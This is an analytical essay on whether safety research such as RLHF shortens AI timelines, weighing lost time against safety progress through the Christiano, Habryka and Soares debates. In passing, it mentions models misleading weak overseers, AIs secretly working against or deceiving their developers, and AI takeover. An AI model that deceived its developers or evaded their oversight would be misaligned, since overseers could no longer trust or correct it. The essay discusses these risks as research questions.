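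John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, answered more directly in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He thought one round of training on human-written dialogues would not have been enough. Several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers each time, could have come "pretty close", though this would have been "non-trivial". So supervised training could have produced something close to ChatGPT, but it would have taken a team that already knew what it was aiming for.

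Later experience favours Habryka on the quality of the method. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (print edition July 2026) credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's success. According to Lambert, many companies in 2023 believed that supervised training was enough, and those that adopted RLHF early came out ahead. He also cites research in which RLHF generalises far better than supervised training to new kinds of task. None of this measures how many people would have used a slightly worse ChatGPT in December 2022, and Schulman's "pretty close" still supports Christiano on that point.

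### How soon others would have done it

Habryka pointed out that no other capabilities lab had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The gap was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. Christiano thought RLHF was certain to come sooner or later. He argued that Schulman's team, which specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models because of GPT-3, would have built it or something as good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted that, because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

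In the interview with Patel, Schulman confirmed the move to language models after GPT-3 and mentioned that Google had already published papers on its chatbots Meena and LaMDA. But Google's chatbots were more for fun than for practical help. Schulman also said that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. The date matters because Christiano expected the public to discover how good language models were by GPT-4's release at the latest.

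Christiano therefore proposed asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT added 2–5% to investment for only those months, and the square-root formula gives one to three days instead of four to nine. But this estimate covers only the effect of launching ChatGPT, not the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had also used its RLHF methods on GPT-4, so without RLHF the excitement over GPT-4 might also have been weaker or later.

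Another commenter objected to this defence, arguing that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who did so achieved nothing, and if not, they are responsible for the harm. Christiano replied that most science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that people have to weigh a harmful side effect against the benefits before calling the work bad on balance. The reply is sound, but it also implies that if RLHF was only a year ahead of its time, its safety benefits count for only a year.

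### Whether the causes add up to too much

Christiano also objected more generally to crediting ChatGPT with $10 billion. Many other things influence how much people invest in AI, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, the invention of the transformer and the release of GPT-3. Christiano argued that if each gets credit on the same scale, the total will far exceed the amount by which investment actually varies.

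Habryka argued that the $10 billion figure was plausible. He suggested that investment might differ by 50% between a good year and a bad one, and that about half of that difference might depend on how well products did. On those assumptions, product success would account for $50–125 billion of investment. The $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which he thought reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

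Both had the arithmetic slightly wrong, as they later agreed. When independent causes combine, their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment has a standard deviation, or typical spread, of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes that each move it by $10 billion could account for all of that spread, because 100 × 10² = 100². If Habryka's 50% is a standard deviation, it comes to $100–250 billion, and a $10 billion effect accounts for between 0.2% and 1% of the variance, which is much easier to defend than 8–20%.

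Another commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total even without any such arithmetic. If a successful company needed both of its founders, removing either one would have removed the whole company, so each founder's effect is the whole company. The same may be true of ChatGPT. If it needed both a strong base model and RLHF, removing either would have removed the entire $10 billion. Someone deciding whether to develop RLHF should then count all of it, and so should someone else deciding whether to train the base model. In the example of three safety teams that each look harmless, the separate effects instead add up to less than the total.

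Christiano's objection is still useful as a warning. Anyone who finds that dozens of events each added $10 billion should check whether those events were necessary.

### The route through reasoning models

Christiano and Habryka argued about RLHF as a way to make chatbots more appealing, but it may have mattered more as preparation for a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a computer checks whether the model solved a problem, such as a calculation with a known answer, so developers no longer need a model of human preferences. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to post-training in 2025.

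Lambert writes that the newer methods build extensively on the infrastructure and ideas of RLHF, and he expects people to see RLHF as the step that led companies to invest in them. If so, an estimate based on ChatGPT's popularity leaves out a second way RLHF shortened the timeline. This second effect could be larger, because reasoning models are better at the kind of work that speeds up AI research.

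The size of the difference depends on when companies would have applied reinforcement learning to language models without RLHF. Christiano, who had discussed this with people at OpenAI before starting the work, said it was never remotely plausible that nobody would think of the idea. That makes a delay of many years unlikely, but not a delay of several months. Lambert doesn't estimate the time saved.

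### What safety gained

Christiano claims that early work on RLHF let researchers observe how a basic method fails instead of speculating about it. He also sees it as useful for more ambitious proposals that use the same technical ingredients, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In his view, the work also taught safety researchers how to implement theoretical ideas and gave them a way to create realistic examples of dangerous behaviour, such as a model learning to mislead a weak overseer.

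Christiano also thinks that holding RLHF back would have gained less time than it seems. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then caught up quickly once they discovered what existing models could already do. He estimates that effects like this cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. On tasks that required it to stick to a given text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased. These gains help users, but they provide little evidence about whether RLHF made catastrophe less likely.

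Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with much smaller models, but was wrong about the size by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime and returned to RLHF when companies needed it anyway. Christiano finds this the most convincing argument that the early work achieved little.

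Nobody in the exchange expressed the safety benefits in months of safety progress, or in any other unit that could be compared with the weeks lost. Suppose the safety field loses exactly one month of progress for each month taken off the timeline. If RLHF shortened the timeline by one to three days, it was worth doing as long as it gave the field more than one to three days' worth of progress, which even a modest research project might do. If it shortened the timeline by 4 to 8 weeks, it had to produce as much progress as the entire field makes in one or two months.

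## What a month of lost time is worth, early and late

If we count one lost month as one month of safety progress, as in the last calculation for RLHF, we leave out everyone besides safety researchers who would have used the time. If dangerous AI arrives a month sooner, legislators also have a month less to write laws, and AI companies have a month less to protect their models from theft. An extra month of safety research makes up for the lost research, but not for the lost time to write laws and protect models.

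### Counting the other preparations

In the comments on Conjecture's essay, Christiano guessed that the exchange rate, C, was about 10 in 2023. He wrote that the figure depends on how many other categories of work reduce the risk from AI and matter about as much as safety research. There might be 2, 10, or 100.

Written as a fraction, this is

**C = value of all preparation in the lost month ÷ value of one month of safety progress**

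If nine other kinds of work are each as valuable as safety research, C is 10. It is also 10 if only two other kinds matter and one of them, say regulation, is worth six times as much as safety research and the other three times as much. Christiano didn't list the categories, and their number depends on how finely someone divides them, since AI policy could be one category or five. The guess is easier to judge as a share. A C of 10 means safety research accounts for about a tenth of the world's useful preparation.

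Christiano called 10 a conservative guess. He was arguing that capabilities externalities are a minor consideration, and a high C makes that harder to argue, so he probably thought the true figure was lower.

Christiano also thought C had been much less than 10 in the past, because so little useful preparation was going on. In a footnote to his defence of RLHF, he argued that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no great harm, partly because people did so little in a week of 2018 to reduce the risk. He expected C to rise as the wider world started to respond to AI. That requires the other preparations to grow faster than safety research. If they all grow at the same rate, a lost month does more harm than it used to, but the number of people doing safety research has grown in proportion, so C stays the same.

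Growth can push C above 1 even if only safety researchers prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers towards problems such as AI risk, at 10–25% a year. If safety research grows at that rate and dangerous AI is eight years away, the field's output in the final month will be 2.1 to 6 times what it is today. Losing that month would therefore mean losing as much progress as the field now makes in 2.1 to 6 months. Crowding would lower these figures.

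Some things get worse with time, which reduces C. Forethought suggests that the years just before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may be unusually dangerous. AI could make engineered pandemics more likely before anyone has used it to build good defences, and great powers may be more inclined to fight while the outcome of the race is still open. If so, a shorter wait avoids some of that danger. One commenter on Conjecture's essay wondered whether someone who puts the chance of catastrophe without AGI above 11%, given nuclear weapons, bioweapons and social unrest, might prefer to take the risk of AGI. If that person also expects AGI to remove those dangers, C could be negative for them.

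### A price in risk

C measures lost time against safety research but doesn't give the value of either. A commenter on Soares's note on differential technological development, apparently the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, directly estimated the value of the time between when people understand the basic shape of what will become AGI and when AGI reaches strong superintelligence. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth around 0.5–1% of the future.

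If a catastrophe would destroy all the future's value, 1% of the future is worth the same as a cut of one percentage point in the risk. At 1% per doubling, and with the length of the period T in days, the value of one more day is

**1% ÷ (T × ln 2)**

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The same day is worth five times as much in a one-year period as in a five-year one, because it makes up a larger part of the whole.

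| Length of the period | Gain from one extra day (percentage points) | Loss from one month less (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0004 | 0.012 |
| 5 years | 0.0008 | 0.024 |
| 1 year | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| 6 months | 0.008 | 0.26 |

For a five-year period, the estimated harm from RLHF is at most 0.0024 percentage points if it shortened timelines by one to three days, and 0.02 to 0.045 points if it shortened them by four to eight weeks. At 0.5% per doubling, all these figures halve. Because the numbers are so small, the commenter reasonably concluded that a project's other effects, such as those on the attitudes of the people who will develop AI, often matter more than its effect on timelines.

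The guess that losing a month adds 0.024 points of risk is hard to reconcile with the guess that C is 10. Together, they imply that a month of safety progress reduces the risk by a tenth of that amount, so five years of work at today's pace would reduce it by only about 0.14 points. Anyone who expects safety research to achieve more has to reject one of the two guesses.

The commenter was also valuing the length of a period, whereas a timeline gives only an end date. Research that brings both ends of the period forward by a month leaves its length unchanged, so by this measure it does no harm. Research that brings only the understanding forward helps by making the period longer. The commenter hoped that keeping the systems people use close to the frontier of what is possible might have this effect. Another participant asked why capabilities work by safety-minded people should move the start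 of the period more than the end. Someone else suggested that people already understand the basic shape of AGI, which may turn out to be a very large transformer trained with something like RLHF. In that case the period has already started, and every day of timeline shortening takes a day off it.

Another respondent rejected the idea that the period has a positive length. They expected people to build superintelligence before understanding what it consists of, unless the theory of how agents work advances. For example, if a genetic algorithm, which breeds programs through random variation and selection, produced the first superintelligence, its makers would probably have no idea what was in it. Understanding would then come after superintelligence, and doubling the gap between them would make things worse. Delay might still help on this view, by giving the theory time to catch up, but the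 value assigned to each doubling can't measure how much.

Forethought's note contains figures that look like another estimate of what lost time is worth. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The note estimates that, if AI does not take over, the future is worth 30–50% more with the 2035 date than with the 2027 one, and 55–90% more than with the 2045 one. The early date is worse mainly because a few people are more likely to seize extreme power, and the late date mainly because authoritarian countries such as China are likely to have more influence.

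If the change in value is spread evenly over the months, each additional month before 2035 adds 0.3–0.5% to the value of the future, and each additional month after 2035 subtracts 0.3–0.4%. The positive figures are more than ten times the value of a month in a five-year period at 1% per doubling. Withholding a research result, such as a training trick, would bring only part of this benefit. In Forethought's later scenarios, AI also improves more slowly once it automates research, partly because whatever makes progress difficult also delays the start. Withholding a training trick would delay the start without making AI harder to improve. Forethought presents the figures as rough, and they exclude the risk of AI takeover, which is the main subject of the timeline calculation.

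Christiano's July 2023 post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* discusses whether evaluators should publish what they learn about AI systems. He thought realistic improvements in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration it causes. If the cut were 20%, the acceleration would be as bad as raising the risk by 2–4% of its current level. Christiano didn't say how many days of acceleration he had in mind, so we can't work out the harm per month from his estimate.

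### Whether the lost month is an early or a late one

If a safety team's technique saves AI developers a month of work today, the world spends a month less with today's systems and reaches each later generation a month sooner. Researchers who need a stronger model to study still have as long with it as they would have had, so they lose a month with weak models. Work that depends on how much time has passed, such as training students or negotiating a treaty, instead loses its final month, when the students would have been most skilled and the negotiators closest to agreement.

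In his 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that direct research on a risk to humanity's whole future tends to be more valuable when the risk is close. People working decades ahead are nearsighted, in Ord's term, and may prepare for a danger that turns out to look quite different. But it is better to set a field's direction early, while it is still easy to change. Recruiting people, improving one's own skills and research that has to be done in sequence are also more valuable the earlier they start. For the decade ending in 2024, Ord advised putting more effort into these foundations and leaving more of the direct research for later.

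Christiano also values late time more. In the 2023 post he guessed that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much for technical safety work as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. By then researchers will be able to study failures in the laboratory, using systems much more like the ones they are worried about. He thought the difference was larger for policy, where one extra day in 2023 was worth far more than two a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times.

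The post considers the objection that most useful policy research might come from altruists who would do it whether or not the danger is obvious. Christiano didn't find this plausible, because the amount and quality of such research had already risen as AI improved. In the thread under Conjecture's essay he went further, writing that most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller.

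Christiano deliberately left out the possibility that AI systems will eventually do much of the safety research, which would let far more work get done in a late day than in an early one. The same systems would also speed up capabilities research, making a late day harder to gain. If AI makes everyone ten times as fast, ten times as much safety work gets done in a late day, but a delay that would have lasted ten days lasts only one.

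### Faster now, slower later

If late time is more valuable, it may be worth giving up some early time to get more late time. Christiano argues that any speedup in AI progress makes this trade to some extent, because faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists the same claim among the reasons people give for thinking fast progress is better for safety.

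The argument depends on the fact that developers also have to raise money, obtain chips, train people and build products, and a clever result can speed these up only so much. Suppose AI laboratories buy every available chip today. They can train larger models next year, but for the next increase they have to wait for TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, to produce more, and the increase after that requires new factories. In Christiano's example from the thread, making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year.

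Christiano's main example in the July post was language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter a lot, there would be a large overhang, because a small additional investment could suddenly make AI much more capable. Improving agents early would use up the easy gains while the underlying models were still fairly weak. Christiano guessed that each day by which this sped up AI would give back half a day later on, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

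The thread gives the break-even case. If the world loses a year now and gets half a year back later, and later years are worth twice as much, it comes out even. More generally, let r be the share of the lost time that comes back and m the value of a later day relative to a day now. For each day lost now,

**net effect = r × m − 1**

measured in days at today's value. Acceleration does harm if r × m is less than 1, so later days have to be worth more than 1/r times as much as present ones before it does any good.

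| Share of the lost time that comes back (r) | Later days worth the same (m = 1) | Later days worth twice as much (m = 2) | Later days worth four times as much (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The first row is there because r can be negative. Christiano points out that r must average zero across everything that drives AI progress, since speeding all of it up by a day brings powerful AI forward by exactly a day. If speeding up some kinds of progress gives back time later, speeding up others must lose additional time later. He expected r to be above zero for neglected areas, because they can expand quickly when money arrives, and below zero for heavily funded ones. He thought r was probably above zero for software and investment in machine learning, and well below zero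 for more or better computing hardware.

Most safety research affects software, so this is good news for the people who do it. An efficiency trick that puts the field 8 days ahead today would take only 4 days off the timeline if r is 0.5. And those 4 days may cost less than C suggests, because the world has exchanged 8 early days for 4 late ones. Each day of final shortening then costs

**(1 − r × m) ÷ (1 − r)**

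days at today's value. With r at 0.5 and later days worth one and a half times as much, this comes to half a day, so a C of 10 that values the month at today's rate would fall to 5. If later days are worth twice as much, it falls to zero. Two projects can therefore shorten the timeline by the same amount and do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether they used up gains that the field would soon have found.

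### The turning point around GPT-3

Christiano's best guess in 2023 was that faster progress had been good on balance until about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and bad since. He thought that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI would have reached its 2023 level in about 2018. Further scaling would have been slower, because the field would already have used up the easy improvements and would be paying for larger training runs. People would also have had more time to respond to a danger they could see.

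The July post contains a more extreme version, in which humanity trains GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. Christiano thinks this would have reduced the risk. Spending would have been prohibitively difficult to increase much further, and slow progress that needs a lot of labour is easier to regulate. AI would already have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, leaving less room for a sudden increase in the number of AI systems at work. For the same reason, he would rather the training run that produces transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He acknowledges that the world's preparedness might have improved enough between 2012 and 2022 to outweigh all this, but doesn't believe it did.

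Conjecture agreed that acceleration had turned from good to bad, but placed the change at GPT-2, a year earlier, or at a similar event that established large language models as the dominant approach. Its reason for caution differed from Christiano's. Conjecture thought the field could easily have taken another path, perhaps a safer one built from smaller, more specialised systems, and that the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 closed off those alternatives. If so, building GPT-3 in 2010 would have committed the world to a dangerous approach ten years sooner, and Christiano's example looks much less attractive.

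The break-even formula helps explain why there should be a turning point. When hardly anyone is preparing, a present day is worth very little and m is high. As preparation increases, the value of a present day gets closer to that of a later one, and m falls towards 1. The share that comes back should also fall as companies invest more in AI, because fewer neglected areas remain for later investment to exploit. Both changes make acceleration worse, and they have probably continued since 2023.

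Even then, Christiano wasn't confident about whether the effect was good or bad. He thought it fairly likely that he would later decide the best safety work began only once people could study the risks directly in real systems, and that faster progress in 2023 had therefore been good. But he wrote that current progress could be significantly harmful if dangerous AI was very close. If r is 0.5 and m is 2, acceleration breaks even. If there is also a one-in-four chance that dangerous AI arrives before the slowdown does, the expected effect is a loss of a quarter of a day for every day of acceleration.

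Despite these views, Christiano discouraged people from speeding up language model agents as a way to help safety. Capabilities researchers were already looking for ways to improve these agents, so a safety researcher who joined them would achieve little.

### Objections to using up the overhang

Conjecture's essay argues that nobody can clearly separate closing an overhang from discovering new capabilities. A team that draws out what existing models can do is making AI more capable, and it has no theory for determining which capabilities are safe in which model. The essay compares each advance to rolling a die that becomes more heavily weighted against humanity as capabilities improve. It suggested in 2023 that GPT-5 might be harmless on its own but might not be when combined with several other techniques.

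Shah replied that Christiano had never denied that the two go together. Christiano claimed that discovering a capability has a good effect as well as a bad one, because it removes an overhang while it uses up time. But this reply doesn't address the possibility that any new capability could be the fatal one. In that case, some of the danger comes when the capability arrives, and a slowdown afterwards doesn't undo that.

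Another commenter asked readers to imagine a world in which an overhang is the only thing holding back AGI. Closing it sooner would then obviously be bad, because the lost time could not be recovered later. At the opposite extreme, the commenter imagined a button that instantly completes half of the remaining capabilities research, then pauses the field for exactly as long as that research would have taken. Pressing it would leave the date of AGI unchanged, and the world would have much stronger systems to study during the pause.

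Real projects fall somewhere between these cases. The commenter thought closing an overhang was clearly good only if somebody was almost certain to close it anyway and closing it early had no further effect on progress. The second condition fails if an impressive demonstration attracts investors, or if people learn something from having longer to use the stronger systems. The commenter first concluded that it was prudent to leave overhangs alone, but later made the weaker claim that closing them usually does much less good than harm, and that proposals to do so deserve extra scrutiny.

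This argument about investors is the best reason to think r might be low or negative. Christiano disagreed with people who claimed that momentum makes acceleration now lead to more acceleration later, citing theory and the previous ten years of AI. He admitted that the issue was not straightforward and that he hadn't seen anyone set out the opposing case properly. The only data offered in the thread came from AI Impacts. Its preliminary finding was that a large advance left the later rate of progress unchanged, which would put r at zero. In the earlier calculation with METR's assumptions, growing research effort erased nearly all of an 8-day lead within three years, which implies an r of about 0.9. These two results cover the whole range that Christiano considered reasonable.

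Christiano expected safety work to regain a large share of the time lost to ideas such as RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting, which are fairly obvious and quick to put into practice. Chip factories are different because even a company that knows exactly what to build needs years to build it.

### Which timelines to work on

Someone choosing a project has to consider how it affects the timeline and how much it can achieve on each possible timeline. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario comes true. A person should weigh leverage along with the likelihood of the scenario, which is a separate question.

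People often argue that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of AI takeover is higher. Forethought accepts both points but thinks the argument leaves too much out. With more time, people who care about the problem can save money, train researchers and learn which approaches work. They may also be able to use AI systems as researchers for longer before superintelligence arrives. But governments and companies would also have longer to act, leaving less of the risk for others to reduce.

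Forethought values work on preventing a takeover by multiplying how much the work reduces the chance of takeover by how valuable the future is if no takeover happens. It rates the future 30–50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, so someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have the same impact. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would manage this. It concludes that work on preventing a takeover probably has most leverage if AI automates its own research in 2 to 10 years, towards the shorter end of that range for people and the longer end for money.

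Other work tries to make the future better if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing AI-assisted coups. Its value depends on how likely the world is to avoid a takeover. Forethought thinks avoiding one becomes more likely with time, so such work probably has the most leverage on timelines of more than ten years.

Losing a month affects researchers and funders differently. A skilled researcher can do useful work in whatever time there is. A foundation with tens of billions of dollars needs years to find and train people who could spend the money well, and on a short timeline much of it would probably still be unspent when AI began to automate its own development.

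## Whether safety research can make up for lost time

The formula subtracts lost time from a project's safety progress, so it assumes that enough progress can make up for any loss. Soares challenged this assumption in the 2022 note on differential technological development. If some alignment research has to be done in sequence, it needs a certain number of calendar years, and Soares argues that progress on other research can't replace them.

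### A toy model of serial research

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks a more realistic figure is 1,800 people taking ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four 25-year strands, which can run at the same time, but adding people can't shorten any of them.

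If AGI is 26 years away and all four strands start now, they will finish a year before it arrives. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, so the strands will be incomplete when AGI arrives, even if the project finishes all 900 person-years of parallel work by itself.

In this example, the field needs only 40 competent people, with 36 doing the 900 person-years of parallel work over 25 years and one on each of the four strands. In Soares's more realistic version, only a twentieth of the work is any good, so the parallel part needs 720 people instead of 36. A field larger than that finishes the parallel part before the strands, so additional parallel work doesn't improve the outcome. In a smaller field, the parallel part may finish last. Thirty competent people would need 30 years for it, so a project that helped them would be valuable.

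The assumption behind the formula therefore fails for one kind of progress, but not for every kind. A discovery that took two years off each of the four strands would exactly make up for two lost years. It would have to shorten all four because the slowest one determines when the research ends. The subtraction still works if S counts only progress that makes the research end sooner.

The cost of losing two years also depends heavily on when AGI would otherwise have arrived.

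| AGI would have arrived in | Time left after losing two years | Is the research finished in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 18 years | No, with or without the loss |
| 26 years | 24 years | Only without the loss |
| 27 years | 25 years | Yes, just |
| 40 years | 38 years | Yes, with or without the loss |

The loss matters only if AGI would have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. The first row implies that people who are sure AGI will arrive within 20 years lose nothing by speeding it up, which makes the model awkward to use as an argument for caution. Soares gave a median estimate of less than "decades" but also expected that if things go well, it will probably be because there was more time. Those longer timelines are the ones in which a lost year does harm.

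### What uncertainty does to the price

Nobody knows to within two years when AGI will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 40 years from now, and the safety research takes 25 years. The research then has a 75% chance of finishing in time. Losing two years shifts the range to 18 to 38 years and lowers that chance to 65%. Each lost month lowers it by about 0.4 percentage points.

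For a small loss of time, the general rule is

**fall in the chance of finishing ≈ months lost × chance per month of AGI arriving just as the research finishes**

The loss is therefore finite, but its size depends on how likely AGI is to arrive around the 25-year mark. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year and the median is ten years away, losing two years lowers the chance of finishing the research before AGI from 17.7% to 15.4%, or about 0.1 percentage points per month lost. With a median of five years, the chance falls from 3.1% to 2.4%, or about 0.03 points per month. In this model, lost time matters less when timelines are shorter, because the research will probably not finish in time anyway.

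These figures range from slightly above the earlier estimate of 0.024 points a month for a five-year period to about 17 times that estimate, assuming that unfinished research leads to catastrophe.

Uncertainty about the length of the strands has the same effect. Soares made up the figure of 25 years as an illustration, and called it optimistic for research that needs several rounds of new concepts. If AGI arrives in exactly 26 years but the strands might need anything from 5 to 45 years, with each length equally likely, a two-year loss lowers the chance of finishing from 52.5% to 47.5%. Uncertainty about which part will finish last also gives parallel work some value again. A project can then make up for the time it uses up if it raises the chance of finishing by at least as much as the lost time lowers it. This remains very hard for work that is almost certainly not the bottleneck.

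### How serial alignment research is

Soares draws his evidence from the history of mathematics and physics. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry each seem to have required someone to withdraw for years and rebuild the basic concepts. Fields also tend to grow around slightly wrong ideas until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three such generational corrections, five years won't be enough, no matter how many people join the field.

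Soares puts studying the behaviour of existing systems at the parallel end, because many people can make observations at once. Much current alignment research falls somewhere between the parallel and serial ends.

In a later post, Soares added that talented newcomers usually start a new line of research instead of advancing an existing one, so quadrupling the number of researchers doesn't finish the job in a quarter of the time. But separate lines can still save time if any one of them would be enough. Suppose each line takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. A single line takes 30 years on average, but the first of three independent lines to finish takes an average of 25.

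A commenter objected that Soares's examples of serial work are all theoretical, and said that engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. Someone replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, but that once researchers have a framework, many engineers can help implement and improve it. This reply is persuasive only if alignment needs such a framework. Another commenter thought a practical craft might be enough to align AI up to a certain level, and that people could use that aligned AI to extend the craft to the next level.

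*How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates the total effort in person-years and concludes that alignment is probably easier than the Apollo programme and perhaps 10–20% done. If progress is measured in person-years, hiring more people can always make up for a lost month. But if most of the remaining work has to be done in sequence, the percentage is a poor guide to when it will be finished.

The model also holds only if serial research is more of an obstacle to aligning AGI than to building it. One commenter asked Soares whether building AGI also takes long strands of serial work. If it does, only progress on those strands brings AGI closer, and a project that advances only the parallel parts of alignment and capabilities doesn't reduce the time available for safety work. The commenter suspected that Soares thought few years of serial work remained on the capabilities side. Soares's note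 gives no evidence for that, and at least one part of that work, building chip factories, takes years.

Another objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which work is serial. Finding out may require results from parallel research, so a field that neglected parallel research might spend years on the wrong work.

Several people doubted that researchers can make much progress on the serial part without stronger AI to study. One argued that most conceptual work on alignment is poor because, without examples and feedback, researchers can't easily tell real progress from plausible mistakes. In interpretability, for example, people can't make sense of the features that a small network learns from handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those in a large network trained on photographs. A line of research that can't start until a certain kind of model exists loses no time if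 that model and AGI both arrive a year earlier.

Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen when AI is close to posing a risk, which is also hard to reconcile with strands of research that have to start decades earlier. An imaginary capabilities researcher in Soares's note argues similarly that few calendar years will remain at that point, but many more researcher-years. Soares answers that the extra researchers would come too late for serial work.

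Neither side has measured how serial alignment research is. Comparing it with general relativity gives a different answer from comparing it with wartime engineering, and each comparison is reasonable for parts of the work. The strict version of Soares's model, in which no amount of parallel progress can make up for two lost years, is much harder to defend than the claim that parallel progress is often overvalued.

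### Replacing calendar time with faster thinking

The model measures strands in calendar years because it assumes that people do the research. AI systems could finish a strand sooner by thinking faster. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny suggest that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. They also imagine a project with thousands of copies or more running at perhaps 50 times human speed. Adding copies would not shorten a strand, but running them faster would. At 30 times human speed, 25 years of thinking takes ten months, and at 50 times it takes six.

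These figures assume that the strand is all thinking. If a tenth of it is waiting for training runs, experiments or human checks, that tenth still takes two and a half years, and the whole strand takes almost three years. Making the AI ten times faster again would save only about five months. Redwood Research similarly argues that, before the handover, people will need at least a few months to work out how to make the handover safe.

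Faster AI research can make up for lost time only if it is also good. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that an AI could work for the equivalent of 30 years on a conceptual problem and achieve much less than people would have in that time. Training an AI to do such work well is hard because people often can't check it quickly. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests starting with experimental research, because AIs that can do it could also test methods for evaluating work that is harder to check and for detecting AIs that secretly work against their developers.

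If AI replaces human researchers, the most valuable months will fall between the first AI that people can trust with safety research and the first AI that is catastrophically dangerous. At 50 times human speed, an AI could do about four years of thinking in one of those months. Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively guess that AIs with a good starting point would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. But a good starting point means AIs that are already trustworthy and competent, and building them is most of the difficulty.

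### Speeding up the skills that safety research needs

The window gets longer if AI becomes good at safety research sooner and dangerous AI doesn't arrive sooner by the same amount. Redwood Research therefore recommends improving the skills that automated safety research would otherwise lack, including conceptual reasoning, strategic judgement and forming accurate beliefs when evidence is poor. Developers could train models on forecasting, games with uncertain rules, or examples from human experts.

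Greenblatt and Stastny expect AI companies to neglect these skills because success is slow to show and hard to measure. If nobody works on them, people may have to wait for AI that is more capable in every respect before handing the research over to it, and more capable AI is more likely to deceive its developers successfully. They admit that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable", but they are much less enthusiastic about making AI more useful in general, since that would clearly speed up AI progress.

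Consider a project that brings AI fit for safety research forward by three months and dangerous AI forward by one. If the window between the two would have been six months, it is now eight. At 50 times human speed, the two extra months allow more than eight years of thinking, but everyone who depends on calendar time loses a month. If the project had brought dangerous AI forward by three months as well, the window would have stayed at six months and everyone who depends on calendar time would have lost three.

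A 2026 LessWrong post replied that the second outcome is a serious risk, because poor judgement, weak conceptual reasoning and unreliability on tasks without a known right answer also hold back AI's work on capabilities. Even narrow training can have broad effects. Training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and chain-of-thought prompting, which looked harmless, helped lead to reasoning models. According to the post, an example of a skill improved by a method that did not also work for other skills would be a reason for more optimism.

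The reply also lists work that needs calendar time, such as advocating a pause in AI development, raising money for new alignment research, and building technology to verify how countries use their computing power. Faster or smarter AI might help with some of this. But the author expects AI companies to have the best models and the most compute, so making AI better at lobbying would probably help the companies more than it helped campaigners for a pause.

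AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If a project takes a month off the timeline, and this also makes such an agreement one percentage point less likely, the expected loss more than doubles, because one percent of ten years is 1.2 months.

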